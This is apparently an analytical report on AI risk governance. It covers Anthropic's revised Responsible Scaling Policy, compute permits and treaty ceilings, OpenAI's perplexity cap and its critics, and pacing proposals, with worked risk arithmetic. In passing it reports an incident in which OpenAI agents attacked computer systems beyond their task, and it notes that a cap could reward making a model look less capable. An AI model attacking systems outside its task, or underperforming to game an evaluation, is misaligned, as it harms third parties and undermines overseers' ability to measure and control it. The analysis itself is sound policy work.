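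Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The main reason it gives for the change is a collective action problem. Society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company stopped to improve its safety while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

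Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new policies. Both work at GovAI, though the views are their own.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Commitment to pause | No general commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by governments | Part of the requirements for more advanced models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
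| Models that automate AI research | Commitment to show that risks are acceptable | Recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety |
| Protections already in place | Required | Still required |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict future requirements, which it could loosen if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will tighten them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

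### Reporting absolute risk instead of limiting it

Anthropic now promises to publish its assessment of absolute risk every three to six months, in documents called Risk Reports. For each type of threat, it must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models.

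If Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to continue, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If a marginal argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of the company's directors. Requiring the trust's approval makes the marginal argument harder to use, but the policy doesn't set a level of risk at which the trust or the board must refuse.

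The reports so far describe risk in words. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic says it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. If the first phrase means 1 per cent and the second 60 per cent, the chance of misalignment that the safeguards don't contain is 0.4 per cent. If they mean 0.1 and 80 per cent, it is 0.02 per cent. Nobody could check such a report against a limit of 1 in 1,000, or combine its estimates with other companies' to get a total for the industry.

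Anthropic must have outside experts review a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version leaves out significant information. The trust can also request a review.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says its biggest change is the move away from implied commitments to pause. He thinks such commitments were a mistake from the start. In his view, a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for its business cost, and works best with ambitious but achievable goals.

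Karnofsky's example of success is protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The old policy required Anthropic to make its models hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes this made many departments cooperate on a goal they would otherwise have neglected. But for models at the next level, the policy would have required protection against theft by governments. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach that level within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years.

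He also argues that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement. When declaring a model dangerous would trigger a pause, a company has a strong reason to conclude that it isn't. Removing that penalty should lead the company to assess risks more honestly. This is a fair point about any limit a company enforces on itself, though it would apply less to one enforced by a regulator with its own experts.

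Karnofsky also doubts that there is a clear line between safe and dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, but more than nine months and an expensive randomised trial later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. He thinks a company that paused during such uncertainty would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, but he doesn't think anyone can write down in advance what would justify one.

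Some critics felt misled. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major revisions and that the early proposals for such policies had included escape clauses. Another critic objected to dividing companies into cautious and incautious ones, as though caution were a fixed trait. It is hard to see how a company is still cautious if it moves as fast as a reckless rival to keep up.

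### GovAI researchers' criticism and partial approval

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would show the public and governments that the company took the danger seriously. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release wouldn't have the same effect.

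They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. They think a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on safety. Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

Their opinion improved after they considered the alternatives. If Anthropic had left the commitment in place and honoured it, it might have fallen behind. If it had instead used the clause about rivals, it would have had a reason to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred an open admission to a promise that Anthropic would probably break. They had always doubted that the company would pause, and they valued the new reports, especially because they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

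If Anthropic would have abandoned the old promise under pressure, the exchange was worthwhile, because outsiders lost little and gained information. But if there was even a moderate chance that Anthropic would have kept it, outsiders may have lost the only rule that required the company to stop when risk was found to be high.

Criticism has continued. The day before Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the risks the company was taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

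### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently in July 2026 (version 3.4), and hasn't restored the old commitment. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. It has since used that freedom to delay its next frontier model by six weeks, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports. A later April revision let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version narrowed access to the complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

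Anthropic keeps a commitment similar to the old one for when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The first condition may be close to being met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this claim on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the threshold. The second condition is much harder to meet, since Anthropic would need clear evidence about models that its rivals haven't released.

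### Can anyone measure the total?

Estimates of total risk are poor, but the alternatives have the same problem. Risk per use and risk per unit of capability both divide expected harm by another quantity, so a company that can't estimate the harm can't calculate them either. Even marginal risk, which experiments can partly measure, requires an estimate of the number of attackers.

A limit can also be useful when estimates are imprecise. Suppose experts' estimates of the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Every estimate in that range exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000, so the experts can tell that the limit has been passed without settling their disagreement. Precision matters when the range includes the limit, as a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 would.

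In that case, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design is safe enough before passengers fly in it. If a regulator had to prove that the design was too dangerous, the same uncertainty would favour the manufacturer. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry put the burden on developers, who should make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely. But Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

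The objection is strongest for dangers without precedent, such as a loss of control over AI systems, where a numerical limit could produce calculations that look precise but mean little. It is much weaker for frequent harms, which regulators can count if companies report them.

### Can one company control it?

A company can promise to limit its own contribution to the industry's total risk, but not to keep that total below a limit. Anthropic's old policy covered only its own models. According to the collective action argument, keeping such a promise could increase the total risk.

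Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 9.6 per cent. If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, that chance falls to 8.6 per cent. The pause would achieve nothing if the yearly chance for each of the other nine rose from 1 to 1.11 per cent. That could plausibly happen if they hurried to take the paused company's customers or missed out on its safety research.

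With three companies, each of the remaining two would have to get about 50 per cent riskier to cancel the benefit. The argument therefore needs more evidence when the frontier has few developers. It also needs more if the company that stops is riskier than average, and less if it is safer. Anthropic describes the danger in general terms but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

Even if a unilateral pause would backfire, a company could still publish a numerical limit for its own models and announce when it exceeded that limit. This wouldn't force the company to fall behind, and if several developers did the same, others could add up their limits. A limit on the total would still need someone with the authority to divide it among the developers. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers and that countries align their rules, but no such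 body has authority over developers in every country.

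## Limits on compute, capability and pace

Because total risk is hard to estimate, several people have proposed limiting something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training, the capability of the finished models, or how quickly new ones arrive. All of these affect risk, but risk could still rise while a developer stayed within any of the limits.

### Tradable permits for training compute

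Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes the scheme closest to carbon trading. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for the compute they used. The regulator would enforce the cap with random audits and escalating penalties.

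Christoph chose compute because it is easy to count. Cloud providers already log and bill it by the hour, whereas judging what a model can do is partly subjective. But the permits don't count compute alone. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and set a risk multiplier:

permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits a year, each covering one unit of risk. With ordinary safeguards, the multiplier is 1 and each unit of compute carries one unit of risk, so the permits cover 100 units of compute. Stronger safeguards lower the multiplier to 0.5, so the same permits cover 200 units.

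| Safeguards | Multiplier | Compute allowed | True risk per unit of compute | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Stronger, rated correctly | 0.5 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Stronger, but overrated | 0.5 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |

The multiplier estimates risk per unit of compute, so this scheme's cap depends on a ratio. If the evaluators get the ratio right, the scheme limits total risk from training, and developers who make their work safer can do more of it. If the evaluators are too generous, total risk exceeds the intended level by the same factor as their error. For example, if they assign a multiplier of 0.5 when the correct value is 0.8, total risk is 1.6 times the intended level. Developers would press for generous ratings, since halving the multiplier doubles the compute they can use. Setting the multiplier also requires the subjective judgements that counting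 compute was supposed to avoid.

Christoph compares the scheme to banking rules that require more capital for riskier assets. Before the 2008 financial crisis, however, such rules let banks hold very little capital against mortgage securities with top credit ratings, and many of those securities turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied.

The way a regulator hands out permits can also weaken a cap. Carbon markets most often give companies free allowances in proportion to their current output, according to Bornstein and Bedi, whose own cap-and-trade proposal for AI is meant to save energy rather than prevent accidents. If an AI regulator did the same and issued as many permits as the formula required, the cap would rise with output, as an intensity target does. Auctioning a fixed number of permits would avoid this, and Christoph suggests spending part of the proceeds on auditors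 for countries that lack them.

Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to be only one layer of regulation. Developers might split a large training run into pieces that each fall below the threshold. The permits also cover only training, so a developer that had paid for a model could let any number of people use it.

### A fixed international ceiling

A stricter proposal would ban large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence (AI much better than people at every mental task)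 to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

The United States and China would lead the council in charge. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing AI chips, and anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions, and other governments could eventually take stronger measures to disrupt their projects.

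Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a ban above a threshold that governments would agree on. Proposed thresholds vary widely. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example with a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit, and a limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running a model. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling low because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as they would allow.

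Capability can keep rising under a fixed ceiling on compute, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a training run at the ceiling could therefore match one that needed 3ᵗ times as much compute at the start. At that rate, a little over six years would cancel the thousandfold difference between the two ceilings (3<sup>6.3</sup> ≈ 1,000). Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

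For this reason, the treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the ceiling would fail without the ban.

Scher and colleagues also accept that limiting training is not enough once someone has built a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI development. Governments would then also have to control how people use the model. The draft treaty dates from November 2025, and AI has since taken over much more of the work of AI development, so a treaty signed today might need those controls from the start. Scher and colleagues admit that no government was ready to sign even the original version.

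### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

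Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They do say that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls it a "way of saying there are no limits", a criticism that is hard to refute until someone suggests a number for the limit.

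OpenAI does have a scale in mind. It favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model that always gives the correct token a 1-in-20 chance has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that gives it a 1-in-10 chance has a perplexity of 10. A capability limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity, and developers would agree not to train any model that scored lower.

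OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He says that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mostly harness what it learned there. Perplexity also captures efficiency gains that a count of operations would miss. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it much better than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

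But Altman and Brockman want to limit how far a model exceeds people, and perplexity doesn't measure that. Language models have long been better than people at guessing the next word, even when they were much worse at almost everything else. Someone would have to work out separately how perplexity relates to a model's advantage over people, and redo the work as training methods changed.

### The dispute over perplexity

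Anthropic replied on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, published the company's own record of pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems, and receive rewards when they succeed.

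A limit on perplexity can allow large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year, the 22-point difference is roughly 16 months of progress.

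*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov's post about research at the group Aether, estimates the size of this gap more generally. The study covered 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its perplexity before reinforcement learning. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent).

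If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Models could still gain about 14 points over two years, compared with 27 without the cap. Ivanov isn't sure the result transfers, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover. Kaplan also expects this shift and considers it a further drawback, because reinforcement learning, which the cap wouldn't cover, has alignment problems of its own. A cap on perplexity could therefore slow capability gains while making each new model more likely to misbehave.

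The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised two further problems in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A model that gives no probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, yet could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but might miss subtler ones or be unsure whether an unusual training method was a trick. A cap rewards a developer for making its model look worse than it is, the opposite of the usual problem with test scores.

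Larsen and colleagues also worry, as Kaplan does according to Lorica, that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during the limit. If the limit ended or a company broke it, that company could use those methods to catch up very quickly, and a thief could use them at any time. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party administered it, and they would like it to cover research on training methods too.

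In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) disputes the requirement to demonstrate safeguards before passing each limit. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that auditors under heavy commercial pressure would probably approve weak arguments, letting companies continue as before. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

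### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

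Amodei thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The essay sets out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Next, they would agree on common standards and speeds with other companies in democratic countries. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

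In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and a waiting period after a company develops a significantly better model. During this period, initially 60 to 90 days, the company couldn't use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the waiting period, which aims to prevent a chain of models from building one another without human understanding. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

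Anthropic has taken two smaller steps. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, when a new model advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for capabilities research. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if necessary.

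### How much time the limits buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay more powerful AI. Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made a separate estimate for a limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research.

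| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |
| At most 15% of compute for capabilities research | About a year for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

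These are rough figures from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low, but their order makes sense. Anthropic delayed one large training run while its other research continued, so the run can start in January with better methods. A waiting period applies to every new model and also slows research, so its effects accumulate.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks can erase a large part of a company's lead over rivals while barely changing the date when someone builds a dangerous model. The delay may also make Anthropic's next model safer or harder to steal, which the forecast of dates doesn't measure.

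A limit on pace gives people time to lower risk per use and total risk, but doesn't itself restrict either. Suppose a planned model would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer finished it today, and safety research reduces that chance by 3 per cent of its current value each month. The chance would be 6.9 per cent after a year's delay and 9.97 per cent after three days. If nobody did the research, it would still be 10 per cent after a year. Existing models can also keep gaining users during a delay, so the harm they cause may grow.

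Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

The 15 per cent limit is also a ratio. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15 per cent initially reduces the compute for this research by more than three-quarters. But if the company's total compute doubles every year, capabilities research will return to its original amount of compute in about two years. Larsen and Dean expect the limit to be insufficient and would use the extra year to negotiate something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo would ideally combine the limit with a waiting period, because the limit slows progress immediately and the waiting period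 works better over the long term.

### Whether a slower pace would hold

For now, Anthropic enforces its own delay. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much the delay meant. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how the company is using its chips.

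The same difficulty affects nearly every limit in this section. A company could keep to a waiting period on the computers that inspectors see and break it on others. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute, and that independent auditors verify the reports, before anyone relies on more ambitious rules.

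Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that verification isn't enough without penalties. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects that banks listen to supervisors because a government can punish them. He doesn't believe the industry can restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries didn't delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Amodei's second essay partly answers this by calling for legislation that would let the government block dangerous training and releases. Even so, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and fears that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if no one develops a better one first.

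In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation but thinks Anthropic's position at the front of the race encourages others to go faster. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland expects this to take many years and would pause capabilities research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American slowdown longer than that would use up the whole lead if China kept going.

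## Each target under rapid growth

Whether or not companies agree to slow down, AI use is probably growing fast enough that the number of accidents will rise even as the accident rate falls. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Li estimates that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

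Capacity only approximates use, because chips can sit idle, and the same chips can run a few expensive agents or many cheap ones. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. The number of agents and the harm each could do therefore depend on which models people run.

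Harm may not rise with capacity either. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). At 4.6-fold growth a year, capacity would have risen by almost half in those three months.

### How fast the rate must fall

If use, probability and severity each change by some factor over a year, expected harm changes by the product of the three factors. It stays constant when:

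growth in use × growth in probability × growth in severity = 1

If use grows 4.6-fold each year and severity stays the same, a company that wants to keep absolute risk constant must cut the probability of harm per use to 1/4.6 of its previous level each year, a fall of 78 per cent. The probability must be 95 per cent below its starting level after two years and 99 per cent below after three. If the average harm also gets 50 per cent worse each year, the probability must fall by 86 per cent a year.

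Such cuts took much longer in older industries. US road deaths per mile, for example, took 59 years to fall by 80 per cent. AI developers can sometimes make such cuts faster. The failure rate on Anthropic's test of reckless behaviour fell by 97 per cent between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, though nobody has shown that harm in real use fell as much.

The required cut also depends on which measure of growth best tracks AI use. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

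| Measure of growth | Growth per year | Yearly fall in the rate that keeps harm constant | Harm after three years if the rate halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use that doubles every year | 2-fold | 50% | Unchanged |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 60% | 2.0 times higher |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 67% | 3.4 times |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold | 70% | 4.5 times |
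| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 75% | 8.0 times |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 78% | 12.2 times |

Halving the accident rate every year, which would be a remarkable achievement in most industries, keeps the total number of accidents from rising only if use no more than doubles each year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the number of people using AI almost daily has more than doubled, but this count leaves out how many agents each person runs. Some kinds of use are growing far faster than anything in the table. For example, the value of OpenAI researchers' own use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, which would be a 4,096-fold increase if it lasted a year.

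### Three years under each target

Suppose a company's agents work 100 million hours in the first year and cause one serious harm per million hours. Each year after that, their hours grow 4.6-fold and the company halves the rate of harm.

| | Starting year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours, millions | 100 | 460 | 2,116 | 9,734 |
| Harms per million agent-hours | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
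| Total harms | 100 | 230 | 529 | 1,217 |

The one-step example near the beginning, with a fivefold rise in use, had the same pattern. Over several years, the gap between the targets becomes very large. The next table sets each target at its starting-year level, except for one looser cap. It uses two capability scales from earlier sections. One is the length of task that agents can finish, which grows 180-fold in three years. The other is a benchmark index that starts at 150 and gains 16.6 points a year.

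| Target | Harms permitted in year 3 | When the company first breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per use: 1 harm per million agent-hours | 9,734 | Never |
| Risk per unit of capability, in hours of task length | 18,000 | Never |
| Risk per unit of capability, in index points | 133 | Year 1 |
| Marginal risk: no more harm than equally safe rivals would cause | 1,217 | Never |
| Marginal risk: at most 100 harms more than if nobody offered such agents | 100 | Year 1 |
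| Absolute risk: at most 100 harms a year | 100 | Year 1 |
| Absolute risk: at most 1,000 harms a year | 1,000 | Year 3 |

The target for risk per use permits eight times as much harm as the company causes in year 3 and would let the company stop improving. The target based on task length is even looser. It would allow 1.85 harms per million hours, so the agents could become almost twice as dangerous per hour of work while the company reported compliance. The same kind of target is nearly as strict as the cap when capability is measured in index points.

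If the rivals had not improved since the starting year, the marginal target would permit 9,734 harms instead of 1,217. The target's strictness therefore depends on how much the company's rivals improve.

Under this growth, if the company keeps halving its rate each year, it can stay within a looser cap of ten times the starting level for only two years. In year 3, it needs a rate 18 per cent lower than halving achieves. In year 4, with almost 45 billion agent-hours, there would be 2,798 harms at the halved rate, and the company would have to cut that rate by another 64 per cent or turn customers away.

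### If growth falls short

Growth could also be far slower than expected. Suppose a regulator forecasts 4.6-fold growth and wants at most 500 harms in year 3. It can cap the total at 500 or require no more than one harm per 19.5 million agent-hours. If the forecast is right, both limits allow the same number of harms.

| Growth in use per year | Agent-hours in year 3 | Harms at the starting rate | Cut in the rate that the cap requires | Harms that the rate target permits |
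|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 173 million | 173 | None | 9 |
| 4.6-fold, as forecast | 9.7 billion | 9,734 | 95% | 500 |
| 10-fold | 100 billion | 100,000 | 99.5% | 5,137 |

With slow growth, the company can meet the cap without doing anything, much as Germany's carbon price fell to zero under a cap in the low-growth case. It must still make the full 95 per cent cut to meet the rate target. With very fast growth, the company can meet the rate target while causing ten times the harm the regulator intended, but it must make its product much safer to meet the cap.

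Whether the extra work in the slow case is worthwhile depends on its cost. Much of the cost of making software safer doesn't depend on how many people use it. If the 95 per cent cut costs $100 million, each harm prevented in year 3 costs about $11,000 under the forecast growth. With slow growth, the same work prevents 164 harms, at about $610,000 each. That might still be worth paying to prevent a death, but not to prevent a lost file.

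### Catastrophic risk over many years

For a catastrophe that could happen only once, counting harms per year makes little sense. What matters is the chance of getting through the whole period. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the risks in successive years, given survival until then, that chance is:

chance of no catastrophe = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

Cumulative risk is one minus the product of each year's chance of no catastrophe. If the yearly risk stays at 1 per cent, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.99 to the power of the number of years, which drops below one half after 69 years and keeps falling towards zero. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, cumulative risk never exceeds about 2 per cent.

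| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Cumulative risk after 10 years | After 100 years | Over an unlimited future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Halves every ten years | 7.2% | 14% | 14% |
| Halves every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The last column is based on the rule that cumulative risk stays below certainty only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number. Yearly risks can shrink and still have no finite sum, as in the row where they are 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But in that row the chance of survival takes about 10<sup>30</sup> years to fall to one half, and for the next century this path is safer than halving the risk every ten years.

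A fixed cap on yearly risk doesn't cap cumulative risk. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows cumulative risk to reach about 1 per cent after a century and 50 per cent after about 6,900 years. That may be acceptable for human purposes, but a limit of 1 in 100 a year clearly isn't, even if everyone obeys it.

A yearly cap can also rule out the safer of two paths. Suppose a world can either stay at a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, or accept 1 per cent a year for five years and 0.01 per cent a year after that. Over a century, cumulative risk is 18 per cent on the first path and 6 per cent on the second. A yearly cap of 0.5 per cent would allow only the first.

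### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

This kind of reasoning can become an argument for speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which builds on an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, presents a model in which faster technological progress can raise the yearly risk of catastrophe and still lower cumulative risk. Catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

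They begin with a yearly risk, called the hazard rate, that depends only on the level of technology. If X is the sum of the hazard over all future time, the chance of survival is e<sup>−X</sup>. Technology passes through each level once, so the hazard at a level contributes to X in proportion to how long people spend there:

contribution to X = hazard rate at that level × years spent at it

Suppose civilisation has to pass through three stages of 20 years each, with hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year, before it becomes safe. The total hazard, X, is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.02, or 0.10, so cumulative risk is 9.5 per cent. At twice the speed, each stage lasts 10 years and cumulative risk falls to 4.9 per cent. The faster path reaches the most dangerous stage 10 years sooner, so its annual hazard is higher from year 10 to year 20. If progress stops permanently in the middle stage, the hazard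 stays at 0.3 per cent a year and catastrophe is eventually certain.

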